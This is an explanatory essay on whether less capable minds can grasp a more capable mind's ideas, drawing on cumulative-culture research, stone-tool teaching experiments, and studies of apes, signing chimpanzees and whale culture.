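# Whether less capable minds can understand ideas from more capable ones

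## Two questions about capable and less capable minds

Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether a mind can understand the ideas of a much more capable one, and mathematicians now face the question in practice with proofs written by computer programs. Anthropologists and biologists have argued for decades over a related question: whether human knowledge builds up over generations mainly because people are intelligent, or because they have good means of passing ideas on, such as speech, writing and hands that can make things. The two questions are easy to confuse, but a thought experiment shows how they differ.

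Imagine a chimpanzee that reasons as well as Isaac Newton but is otherwise ordinary. It cannot speak or write, it has a chimpanzee's hands, and it lives among ordinary chimpanzees near a coast. Over the years it works out that chewing a certain bitter leaf cures a stomach complaint and that the moon's pull raises the tides.

Use of the leaf might outlive the chimpanzee that discovered it, because others can watch the animal chew it and a few may copy, even though they see nothing that connects the leaf with the cure. If a chimpanzee worked out that the moon causes the tides, the others would have no behavior to copy, and it could point at the moon and then at the water for the rest of its life without conveying the idea.

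If the whole troop could speak but their minds were otherwise unchanged, the animal could tell its companions that the moon pulls on the sea. They would hear every word but might still not understand the claim, because they have no concept of a force that acts across empty space and no obvious way to arrive at one. Speech would settle the channel question, which is whether an idea can reach another mind at all, but not the comprehension question, which is whether that mind can make sense of it.

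The story gives the chimpanzee something it probably could not have. Newton reasoned with numerals and geometry that other people had worked out before him. Henrich (2009), in *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation*, describes experienced European explorers who were stranded in Australia, Amazonia or the Arctic and froze, starved or poisoned themselves where a local teenager would have survived. Their brains were as good as anyone's, but they lacked what the locals had learned from their elders. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, add that counting systems and fractions are also inherited tools, which make people who learn them better at solving problems. We therefore can't treat intelligence and the means of passing on ideas as independent causes and simply weigh one against the other, which makes the channel question harder than it first looks.

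### Cumulative culture, channels and fidelity

Cumulative culture is knowledge that improves over generations beyond what one individual could work out alone. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, gives the smartphone and the standard model of particle physics as examples. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, break the process into four steps: somebody changes a behaviour, others learn the change, the change makes the behaviour work better, and the sequence repeats so that improvements accumulate. Researchers call this a ratchet, after the toothed device that turns only one way. Most traditions lack the repetition. Meerkat pups, for instance, learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but the behaviour doesn't keep improving. The four steps don't require a result beyond any individual's reach, so homing pigeons that shorten a route from one pairing to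 the next can qualify. Some of the disagreement over animal culture therefore stems from researchers using different definitions.

A channel is any way an idea passes from one mind to another: demonstration, gesture, speech, writing, or a made object. Fidelity is how much of a skill or idea is preserved when it is passed on.

A simulation in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) shows most clearly why fidelity might matter so much. It treats a group's culture as a list of traits. The group starts with two of ten possible basic traits and goes through 5,000 events. In each event, it invents another basic trait, combines two existing traits, modifies one, or loses one. The rate of loss represents poor fidelity, since earlier modelling had found that a trait's lifetime grows exponentially with the accuracy of copying. Small reductions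 in loss were enough to start cumulative culture. Combining and modifying traits mattered less, and inventing basic traits hardly mattered.

This does not show that fidelity matters more than intelligence, because combining two tools or improving one also takes thought, and Lewis and Laland count both as forms of innovation. The ceiling of ten basic traits also limits what invention can contribute, although they report similar results with a higher ceiling.

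A little algebra shows the same thing from the learner's side. In Henrich's 2009 set-up, each person invents a useful novelty with probability ε. Anyone who doesn't invent it observes k other people and picks it up from each with probability λ. Suppose that each generation learns from the one before and that the share of people who have the novelty settles at p. A person goes without only by failing to invent it and also failing to get it from all k others, so

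p = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − λp)^k.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Henrich's. If one person in a hundred invents the novelty, everyone observes five others, and λ is 0.1, about 2% of the population ends up with it. If people are ten times as inventive, the share rises to about 18%. If inventiveness stays at one in a hundred but λ rises to 0.4, the share rises to about 89%. For the chimpanzee with Newton's mind, λ is close to zero for nearly everything it discovers, so its discoveries are lost when it dies.

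But Henrich's λ combines the learner's ability, the character of the novelty, and the other person's willingness or ability to pass it on. λ could be low because people can't speak, or because they can speak but others don't understand them. The formula gives the same result in both cases, so it can be used to predict how far a novelty spreads but not to identify what stopped it.

Charbonneau and Bourrat (2021), in *Fidelity and the grain problem in cultural evolution*, challenge the common claim that accurate copying "rather than brute intelligence" explains human success. They object that measured fidelity depends on how finely one describes what people pass on. If a woman bakes her grandmother's bread with the same ingredients but kneads it in her own way, she has copied the recipe faithfully but not the hand movements. They conclude that there seems to be no fact about whether transmission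 is faithful independent of a researcher's own framework. That may go too far, since a researcher can often say which details the bread needs in order to rise. But anyone who claims high fidelity still has to specify what was copied faithfully, because people can pass on a procedure intact without passing on the reason for it.

### Using, checking and understanding an idea

A patient with type 2 diabetes takes a tablet twice a day, as the label directs, and her blood sugar falls. She is using the idea behind the tablet, and she gets the same benefit whether or not she knows why it works.

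A statistician randomly assigns patients to take either the tablet or a dummy pill, then compares the two groups' blood sugar after six months. The statistician is checking the idea, which means establishing that it is correct, with or without understanding why. This requires understanding trials, but the statistician can know very little about what the drug does inside the body.

A specialist understands the idea because she can explain why the tablet lowers blood sugar, answer new questions about it, and work out what to expect in a patient whose kidneys are failing. The patient depends on the statistician, who may not need to depend on anyone who understands the drug. The three abilities can therefore belong to three different people, and a mind that can't acquire one of them may still have the others.

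Philosophers make a related distinction between understanding something and knowing it on trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives an example from Duncan Pritchard. Someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows why the tides rise and fall, but we would expect her to keep asking questions until she sees how the moon's gravity produces them. Several philosophers say the difference lies in what a person can do. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the rest.

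Feeling that one understands an idea is a poor guide to whether one does. People commonly believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but get it badly wrong when they have to explain it.

Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding just by telling them something. If someone reliable tells me that a train leaves at 4:15, I then know it too, but a teacher who explains how type 2 diabetes works can't be sure that the student will understand it. Linda Zagzebski holds that each person has to grasp a thing first-hand, and Alison Hills holds that understanding is a skill, which can't be passed on by word of mouth. Their opponents offer a simpler example, in which someone arrives late and says "traffic", and the listener understands at once why she is late. On this view, telling can pass on understanding if the listener already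 has the right background knowledge, in this case about roads, cars and appointments.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Both accept that words alone are not enough for diabetes and that the late arrival doesn't need to give a lecture. Whether a less capable mind can understand a more capable one's ideas depends on the scaffolding. If a patient teacher can build it in any listener, those ideas are open to everyone in principle, but if some minds cannot hold some of it, no amount of telling will make them understand the ideas that require it.

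### Why "more capable" is not one scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, the common picture of minds on a single scale, with chimpanzees below humans and a future machine above. To give every mind one score, you would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each should count, and combine the results. A different list and weights, about as plausible, would give a very different score, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no principled way to choose. They propose instead that intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Since there are many goals and environments, there are many respects in which one mind can outdo another. Human abilities are uneven too. People learn languages easily, but their working memory is tiny, they read slowly, and they soon lose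 facts and skills.

The argument assumes that abilities at different tasks are only weakly correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that in humans the puzzles in IQ tests may correlate with something broader, and to that extent a single number loses less information. Their criticism also leaves room for some comparisons. If one mind beat another at every task, no choice of weights could reverse the order. Otherwise, "more capable" needs a stated domain, and capability is best defined as how well a mind solves problems in that domain.

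If minds don't fall on a single scale of capability, a mind can be hard to understand because it is different, even if it is no more capable. People have trouble working out even what an octopus wants. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect artificial intelligence to be stranger still, and so easier to misread, because its workings are unfamiliar.

Within a single domain, too, one mind can be ahead of another because it is faster, holds more in memory at once, or knows more. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, the two strongest influences on an IQ score are how many novel questions a person can answer in a fixed time and how well she can manipulate half a dozen mental images, so IQ tests mostly measure speed and working memory. All three gaps have remedies, since a slow reader can take longer, pencil and paper can extend a small memory, and a teacher can supply missing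 knowledge.

Extra time and a written copy would not help a mind that cannot form the concepts involved. If no chimpanzee in the troop can form the idea of a force acting at a distance, none of them will understand the sentence about the moon, however long they study it. But a listener who merely lacks a concept looks the same from outside as one who cannot form it, because neither can follow the explanation. A year of failed lessons is some evidence of a real limit, but the lessons may just have been bad. The remedies also have practical limits. No living person could finish an explanation that took three hundred years to read, even if every page were perfectly clear.

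### The main positions

On the channel question, Henrich and Muthukrishna hold that human cleverness comes from sharing information across communities and generations. They argue against what they call the "Great Brain" theory, which they illustrate with the psychologist Steven Pinker's picture of invention: "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". Derex considers it an open question how much cumulative culture depends on individuals' reasoning about causes, and notes experiments in which people improved simple tools without copying others closely. On the comprehension question, some philosophers hold that every kind of mind is subject to cognitive closure, meaning that there are truths whose concepts it cannot form. The physicist David Deutsch instead holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained.

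## Teaching people to make stone tools by sight, gesture and speech

Henrich's formula uses a single number for both a learner's ability and how well an idea reaches her. Experimenters can separate the two by teaching similar people the same skill through different channels and comparing the results. Several teams have done this with stone knapping, which is striking sharp flakes off a block of stone. Most wanted to know whether language evolved because it helped people teach toolmaking, but their results are also evidence about how much the channel matters, because the learners in the different groups are about equally intelligent.

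### What it takes to strike a flake

A knapper hits a block of flint, called the core, with a hammerstone to break off a flake. *Experimental Evidence for the Co-Evolution of Hominin Tool-Making Teaching and Language*, by Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, lists the conditions for doing this successfully. The blow should land on a flat surface, about a centimetre from its edge. The angle between that surface and the face below it must be under 90 degrees, and ideally about 70. That face should have a ridge to direct the force. If the blow is too light, no flake comes off, and if it is too heavy, the core may crack into many pieces.

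A beginner can't easily work this out from a finished flake. Archaeologists can measure the angle on one, but someone who doesn't know that the angle matters has no reason to look at it. Watching an expert helps only partly. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the speed of the blow hides details such as the exact point of impact. A beginner may also see the expert turn the core over and over without realising that the expert is looking for a ridge.

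### From finished flakes to full speech

In their 2015 experiment, Morgan and colleagues gave 184 students at the University of St Andrews a five-minute lesson. Each student then had up to 20 minutes to strike as many good flakes as possible from a core weighing about a kilogram. There were five kinds of lesson:

- **Reverse engineering:** the pupil had a core and hammerstone to practise with, but saw only flakes that the tutor had made.
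- **Imitation/emulation:** the pupil also watched the tutor at work, but they could not interact.
- **Basic teaching:** the tutor could slow down, turn to give a better view and adjust the pupil's grip.
- **Gestural teaching:** tutor and pupil could also point, nod and mime, but not make a sound.
- **Verbal teaching:** they could do all of this and talk.

The students learned in chains of up to five or ten people. A trained knapper taught the first student, who took the test and then taught the second, and so on. Each kind of lesson had six chains. Tutors in the three teaching conditions earned more if their students did well.

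The students produced more than 6,000 pieces of flint over two centimetres across. The researchers judged whether each piece had a usable edge, which made it "viable", and scored its quality with a formula:

quality = (cutting edge ÷ mass^(1/3)) × (1 − e^(−0.31(d − 1.81)))

Here d is the flake's diameter in centimetres. If a flake doubles in every dimension, its edge doubles and its mass goes up eightfold. The cube root of eight is two, so the first part of the formula stays the same and big flakes don't score lower just because they are heavy. The second part lowers the score of flakes that are too small to hold. It cuts the score by about 94% for a flake two centimetres across, but only about 27% for one six centimetres across.

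These are the estimates for the first student in a chain, the one with an expert tutor:

| Measure | Reverse engineering | Imitation/emulation | Basic teaching | Gestural teaching | Verbal teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total quality | 13.0 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 23.6 |
| Viable flakes | 15.8 | 18.3 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| Share of flakes that were viable | 55% | 58% | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| Viable flakes per minute | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.55 | 2.95 | 3.37 |
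| Share of core used | 44% | 46% | 53% | 51% | 59% |
| Chance that a blow gave a viable flake | 3% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Pupils who watched an expert did hardly better than those who only looked at her flakes. The share of viable flakes rose most when the tutor could slow down and correct the pupil's grip, and allowing gesture or speech as well raised it little further. Pupils who could talk to their tutor did best on other measures, such as the chance of a successful blow. The estimates are uncertain. For total quality, the 95% interval runs from 14.6 to 26.7 with gesture and from 17.0 to 31.9 with speech.

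By the fifth student in a chain, the advantage of being taught was gone, and all five groups performed at close to the level of people who had only ever seen flakes. In transcripts of the talking group, students kept mentioning the edge of the striking surface, and about 93% of what they said about it was correct. They also kept telling each other how hard to hit, though only about 38% of that advice was correct. What they said about the ridge was almost always right, but by the fifth student hardly anyone mentioned it. Charbonneau and Bourrat ask what exactly people copy faithfully, and in this group it wasn't always the most accurate advice.

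Morgan and colleagues attribute the loss to the five-minute lessons and expect that time to practise between lessons would have slowed it. That seems likely, but their experiment didn't test it.

### Does speech add anything to gesture?

Morgan and colleagues conclude that teaching helps people learn to knap, and that language helps most. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, point out that speech was not significantly better than gesture on any of the six measures in Morgan's data, as Morgan's supplement also shows. Morgan and colleagues base their claim for speech on the six measures taken together, since all six estimates are higher with speech than with gesture.

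All six measures favoured speech, but they aren't independent, because they describe the same 75 people and their flakes. A few naturally good knappers in the talking group could have raised all six. The data lean towards speech, but less strongly than six independent measures would. Those would all favour speech by luck only once in 64 experiments if it made no difference.

Morgan's design has another gap. Everyone who could talk could also point, so the experiment can't say what speech does without gesture. Cataldo and colleagues tested that with 71 people from two English universities. One skilled tutor gave five-minute lessons by gesture alone, by speech alone, or by both, and a control group had no lesson. They used Morgan's quality formula, but averaged the score over each person's flakes, so their quality figures aren't on the same scale as Morgan's totals. The averages were:

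| Measure | No instruction (10 people) | Speech alone (23) | Gesture alone (27) | Gesture and speech (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viable flakes | 4.3 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Share of flakes that were viable | 15% | 19% | 27% | 30% |
| Cutting edge (mm) | 18.8 | 18.6 | 24.7 | 28.7 |
| Flake quality | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

People who had only spoken instruction did no better than people who had none, and did significantly worse than the gesture group on all four measures. They also rated their lesson as a less effective way to learn a mechanical task, giving it an average of 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.5 from the gesture group.

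There were no statistically significant differences between people taught by gesture alone and people taught by gesture and speech. I'm wary of taking this as proof that speech adds nothing.

 

The group taught with both gesture and speech had the highest average quality and the longest cutting edges, but it had only 11 people, and a study this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. The evidence that speech alone failed is stronger, although a single tutor taught everyone, and someone used to teaching with her hands may explain things badly without them.

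Laland, one of Morgan's co-authors, thinks that language first evolved for teaching relatives. His case in *The origins of language in teaching* (2016) rests partly on how much a few words can add to a demonstration. Saying "here" or "like this" takes the tutor almost no effort and shows the pupil which of the movements to copy. But "here" only helps if the tutor is also pointing at something. Cataldo's result is therefore evidence against replacing gesture with speech, but much weaker evidence about adding speech to gesture.

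### Skill in the hands and rules in the head

In both experiments, participants could make simple flakes in any order. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, instead taught a method in which the knapper must turn the core over after each flake and strike the next blow on the scar that the last flake left. Thirty beginners were split into three groups of ten. One group watched an expert, one learned from him by gesture, and one watched him while he explained and answered questions. Everyone worked on identical bricks, so nobody had easier material. Half an hour later, each beginner tried again alone with a new brick.

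With the expert present, the speech group made about 80% of their flakes using the method, compared with 59% for the gesture group and 6% for those who only watched. When the learners worked alone, the figures fell to 53%, 5% and 2%. The gesture group still worked both faces of the brick, but most of their blows now landed on its original surface instead of on a scar.

The gesture group had fallen less far behind in striking skill. Lombao and colleagues also calculated the mass each person removed per blow. The speech group scored 14.0 and the gesture group 10.4, a difference that was not statistically significant, while those who only watched scored 6.0 and the expert 23.0. Gesture seems to have taught people how to hit the brick, but not which rule the expert was following. They could copy him while he was there without realising that the scar mattered. A teacher who speaks can state the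 rule in one sentence, which a pupil can repeat to herself after the teacher has left.

Ten people per group is very few, but the gap between 53% and 5% is large. The result also helps explain why speech has shown no clear benefit in teaching people to make later, more elaborate tools. In *The Role of Verbal Interaction During Experimental Bifacial Stone Tool Manufacture*, by Putt, Woods and Franciscus, 24 beginners spent an hour a week for five weeks learning to make handaxes, large tools flaked on both faces. One group was taught with speech and the other without. An assessor who didn't know about the two groups found the handaxes of those taught with speech no better than the others'. Measurements of shape and symmetry showed no difference either, and the group taught without speech produced more efficient flakes.

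Putt and colleagues think the talking group tried to copy techniques that were still too hard for them. If so, they had learned the instructor's strategy through speech but didn't yet have the skill to carry it out, and grading only the finished handaxes would not show that learning.

An earlier study by Ohnuma and colleagues found no benefit from speech in teaching people to make Levallois flakes, which the knapper shapes on the core before striking them off. But it scored each attempt only as a success or a failure, which could hide smaller differences.

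Long practice can improve people's understanding of toolmaking more than their skill at it. *How Prediction Based on Sequence Detection in the Cerebellum* quotes a report by Stout and Hecht on people who averaged 167 hours of knapping practice over 22 months. Their understanding of the task clearly improved, but their perception and movement improved relatively little.

### What people can work out without a teacher

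Even Morgan's students who saw only flakes made about 16 viable ones each, so people may not need to be taught at all. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, gave 28 people a glass hemisphere, a river cobble, a granite block and a box they could open by cutting a rope. Nobody mentioned cutting or stone tools. Each person worked alone for up to four hours.

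Of the 28 people, 25 knew no knapping technique beforehand, and each of them came up with at least one. Two of them had never heard of stone tools, and both made their first cutting tool in under 25 minutes. Snyder and colleagues argue that teaching in the earlier experiments may only have sped up something people could work out for themselves.

That looks right for simple flakes. But the glass was easy to work, and the flakes had the shallow striking platforms typical of beginners. Making a sharp edge is also much easier than getting as many good flakes as possible out of a core. The result doesn't settle how the earliest toolmakers learned, either. Some archaeologists argue that they must have taught one another because trial and error with sharp stone is dangerous. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* responds that nobody appears to have published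 data comparing injuries under different ways of learning.

If people can work out simple things alone, teaching should matter more as things get harder to work out. *The value of teaching increases with tool complexity in cumulative cultural evolution* (Lucas, Kings and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 624 people, though not with stone tools. Some built a paper boat to carry marbles, and others built a marble carrier from pipe cleaners. In a pilot study, beginners could copy the boats just by inspecting them, but they needed the maker's help to copy the carriers accurately, because the fuzzy wires hide how they are joined.

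Most participants worked in chains of ten. They could inspect earlier tools, watch people build them, or get spoken help from earlier builders, who weren't allowed to touch the materials. Both tools improved along the chains, which started with beginners. Morgan's chains got worse, but they started with an expert and so had skill to lose.

The way people learned made no detectable difference to the boats. The carriers improved faster with teaching than with watching, but not clearly faster than with inspecting finished tools. The comparison with watching was also a little unfair, because watchers missed part of the build by the person two places ahead of them, whereas the other groups could inspect that person's finished carrier or hear about its whole design. The better evidence for teaching is that, although the tools made after an unusually good carrier tended to be worse, the drop was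 smaller when the carrier's maker could explain what she had done. Because there were only two kinds of tool, Lucas and colleagues can't rule out that something about pipe cleaners other than their hidden joins made the difference.

### Short lessons for people who already speak

All these learners grew up with language. Even a student who teaches in silence knows the word "edge" and what an explanation is, so the gesture groups don't show what a species without speech could do. Most of the lessons also lasted only minutes, whereas learners in *Neuroplasticity enables bio-cultural feedback in Paleolithic stone-tool making* had about 80 hours of training just in making handaxes.

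Stout (2005) studied stone-adze makers in Langda, a village in Indonesian Papua where apprenticeships last for years. He thinks experiments are poorly suited to studying the cultural side of knapping. Putt and colleagues cite his finding that talk between expert and apprentice matters most for complex technical concepts. This finding fits Lombao's result better than the idea that speech is useless for toolmaking.

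The best channel therefore depends on what someone is trying to pass on, though none replaces practice. A finished object is enough when people can see how it was put together, as with the paper boats. A beginner's blow improves most with a teacher who can slow down, point and move the beginner's fingers, while words without gestures barely help. Speech matters most for a rule that people don't notice by looking, such as striking the last scar, though the evidence for this comes mainly from tests with 30 people and some bricks.

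These experiments measured what people made, not whether they could explain it. A beginner can follow the rule about the scar without knowing that the scar gives her a better surface to strike. In that case, she has learned an idea through speech that she can use but doesn't understand.

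## Apes, whales and bees: capable animals with little accumulated knowledge

The toolmaking students all had human brains, so the experimenters could vary the channel without also varying the kind of mind. Other animals differ from people in both, which makes it harder to say why their knowledge doesn't build up.

Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. *Animal cognition and the evolution of human language* points out that they know far more than these calls express. They keep track of group members they can't see, recognise individuals and their rank, and learn from one another which colour of food to eat. They have no calls for any of this. Even with better calls, though, a vervet might have little to tell the others that they couldn't find out for themselves.

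### The same tests for apes and toddlers

If people accumulate knowledge only because they are generally more intelligent, a small child should beat an ape at every kind of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from reading. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and were ten years old on average.

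Everyone did the same 16 tasks. Ten were physical, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as finding food from a person's cues. These are some of the average scores:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a reward that changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
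| Getting food with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Finding food from a person's cues | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Gesturing to get hidden food | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Working out what someone meant to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that adults' other mental advantages come largely from using those skills to learn from their culture.

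The demonstration task accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees in the social score. That score averages three scales, and one of them consists only of this task, which had three trials. Averaging just the other two scales would shrink the children's lead from 38 points to about 20. Still, this task comes closest to measuring what cumulative culture needs, the ability to learn a solution from someone else.

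Herrmann and colleagues mention another interpretation of their results. Children also did better on physical tasks that involved a hidden cause, such as a reward that rattles inside a cup, so people may be unusually good at thinking about causes they can't see, including other people's intentions. That would be a difference in reasoning as well as in social skill, and the chimpanzees in the tide story would need this sort of reasoning.

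Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, don't think the comparison was fair. The apes took the tests in cages and were much older than the children, and most apes in such studies have had far less practice with human gestures. In an earlier pointing experiment, two apes raised among people did about as well as children, though that is only two animals. Herrmann and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection. Earlier work on the same social tasks gave no sign that apes do better with another ape in the human's place, and if cages had upset the apes, they should have scored lower on the physical tasks too. But raking in food with a stick takes no experience with people, so the objection about practice still applies to the social tasks.

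The tie on physical tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons for *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, and the monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes a similar claim for birds. Tests on which so many species score alike may be too coarse to detect differences in intelligence. Toddlers' brains will also keep growing for years, so the scores can't show how much of adults' lead over apes comes from culture and how much from brain development.

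### One box, three prizes

*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) describes an attempt to observe knowledge accumulating, using a puzzle box with three stages. Pushing a door aside gave the animal a piece of carrot. Pressing a button let the door slide further and gave it some apple, and turning a dial then gave it grapes. Children aged three and four received stickers instead, which got larger and more attractive with each stage.

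Four groups totalling 33 chimpanzees had the box for 30 hours. One chimpanzee reached the grapes in the last stage, and four more reached the apple in the second. Capuchin monkeys had the box for 53 hours, and none reached the last stage. The children had it for two and a half hours in small groups, and 15 of the 35 solved all three stages. Kevin Laland, one of the researchers, says in CBS News' *Why chimps didn't invent computers* that the successful chimpanzee's solution didn't seem to spread. In other groups, the team trained a female to demonstrate every stage, but this didn't help much.

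The children told each other what to do, copied each other and gave away stickers they had won, 215 times in total. The animals never taught one another or gave food away voluntarily. All 15 children who finished the box had been taught, had mostly copied others' moves or had received gifts. None of the 11 children without any of this support finished. Dean and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations, such as dominant animals hogging the box or theft discouraging the animals that solved it, and found little sign of them.

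The study didn't include children working alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for at most 20 minutes each. Nine finished it, compared with 15 of the children in groups, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Being in a group seems mainly to have helped children get started, since 19 of the lone children didn't solve even the first stage, compared with 8 of those in groups.

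Reindl and colleagues conclude that the box can't be used to show that culture takes children beyond what one child could do alone. About a quarter of the children working alone did in 20 minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees did in 30 hours. Teaching and copying can't explain this difference, because these children had no one to teach them or to copy. They may have been better at the problem than the chimpanzees, or they may just have had more experience with buttons and dials.

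Chimpanzees may also be slow to give up a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers taught chimpanzees a laborious way to open a box and then let them watch a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Most stuck with the old way. When the experimenters made the old way much less efficient, most of those that watched a skilled animal switched to the quicker one. Dean and colleagues found no such conservatism with their own box, so it can't be the whole explanation. But chimpanzees that change methods only when they have to will miss many small improvements.

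Some researchers think wild chimpanzees do build on earlier techniques to a modest degree. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the case made by Christophe Boesch, who studied them for over 30 years. He compared techniques such as nut-cracking and digging for honey at different sites and argued that local groups had added steps to a simpler shared repertoire. He inferred this from how the techniques differ today, and nobody saw the groups add the steps. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner says that cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species if it exists, but that the puzzle box experiment doesn't show that chimpanzees lack it.

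### Apes with words, signs and symbols

A more direct test is to try to teach an ape language. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes took in an infant chimpanzee named Viki and raised her like a child. They trained her to speak, partly by moving her lips with their fingers. After about six years, she could say only "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up", and not clearly.

For decades, many scientists thought monkeys couldn't speak because of the shape of their throats, based on plaster casts of a dead monkey's vocal tract. Fitch, de Boer and colleagues (2016), in *Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready*, instead used x-ray videos of live macaques to build a computer model of the sounds a macaque could make if a human brain controlled its vocal tract. According to Newswise's *Why can't monkeys speak?*, the range was enough for thousands of distinct words. *Monkey vocal tracts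 are speech-ready* concludes that speech required changes in the brain, not new vocal anatomy.

Philip Lieberman, in a 2017 comment on the paper, objected that a monkey's vocal tract can't make the full range of human speech sounds, and that both anatomy and the brain had to change for speech to evolve. He may be right about the full range, but a language doesn't need it. Many human languages have five vowels or fewer, and *Evidence of a Vocalic Proto-System in the Baboon* reports that baboons already make sounds resembling five human ones. So an ape's imperfect vocal tract wouldn't limit her to four words, though it would give her an accent.

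The harder limit seems to be deliberate control of the voice. *From hand to mouth* reports that monkeys need more effort to prepare a voluntary call than a hand movement, and that they have very little voluntary control of the larynx. Researchers dispute how far this applies to apes. In *Chimpanzee utterances refute purported missing links for novel vocalizations and syllabic speech* (2024), Ekström, Gannon and colleagues analysed old footage of two other chimpanzees, Johnny and Renata, apparently saying "mama". They played one clip of each to 61 people, who thought they were hearing humans with speech disorders and reported "m" more often than any other consonant. Ekström and colleagues argue that chimpanzees have the neural building blocks for speech. That is a reasonable claim, but one word from two animals, probably learned for rewards, is far from conversation.

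Apes control their hands much better than their voices, so in 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned about 130 signs in just over four years. She later adopted an infant, Loulis, and Roger Fouts and his colleagues used only seven signs in front of him, so that he would have to learn the rest from chimpanzees. He learned about fifty over five years. Chimpanzees could therefore sign to each other and pass signs on to a new generation, but the signs were mostly names, requests and invitations to play. There is no good evidence that Washoe used them to explain how anything worked.

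Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, became a sceptic. Nim learned about 125 signs, but his strings of signs got longer without adding information, and video showed that he often repeated what his teacher had just signed. Terrace saw the same repetition in film of Washoe. These findings make it doubtful that the apes could have combined signs to state a new idea, though the signs may still have meant something to them, since they used them to get particular things.

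The bonobo Kanzi got further. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues tried to teach his adoptive mother to communicate by touching symbols on a keyboard. She learned very little, but Kanzi, an infant playing nearby, picked up the symbols without lessons. He also came to understand a good deal of spoken English. In a test of 660 spoken requests, many unusual, he carried out about 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. This seems to strengthen Leavens's point about upbringing, because an early start among people gave Kanzi abilities that most captive apes never show.

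Nicholas Toth and Kathy Schick also showed Kanzi how to strike stone flakes, which he used to cut a cord and open a box of food. He worked out his own method, throwing the stone at a hard floor. But even after years of practice, he struck flakes less skilfully than the makers of the oldest tools then known, from about 2.6 million years ago. This may be partly because bonobos have long fingers and short thumbs. Beginners in Snyder's experiment, by contrast, worked out how to make flakes within hours, without a teacher. Other bonobos at Kanzi's centre also learned to make flakes, but the published accounts don't describe one of them improving the technique and another building on that improvement.

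Better channels of communication helped, but none led to knowledge building up over generations. That is limited evidence, because these projects involved only a few animals over a few decades, and people with fully modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. It is more telling that the apes said so little even after they had learned signs.

### Whales, dolphins and the lack of hands

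Unlike Viki, whales and dolphins easily learn new sounds from one another, but they have no hands. The sperm whale has the largest brain of any animal, at about eight kilograms, though this is partly because its body is so large.

Learned habits can spread quickly among whales. In the late 1990s, Michael Noad and colleagues recorded humpback whales off eastern Australia abandoning their song for a different one, apparently brought by a few males from the west coast. Within about two years, nearly all the singers had switched. Humpback songs also become more elaborate as singers modify them each year. But Jenny Allen and colleagues found that when a foreign song takes over, it tends to be simpler than the old one, so the accumulated complexity is lost.

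Useful techniques spread too. In 1980, observers in the Gulf of Maine saw one humpback slap the water with its tail before surrounding fish with bubbles. By 2007, over a third of the humpbacks there had done it, and records of which whales spent time together suggest they learned it from companions. Hal Whitehead and his co-authors studied the logbooks of nineteenth-century whalers in the North Pacific and found that within a few years of whalers arriving in an area, their success rate at harpooning sperm whales fell by more than half. Whitehead thinks whales that had experience of the boats showed others how to escape them.

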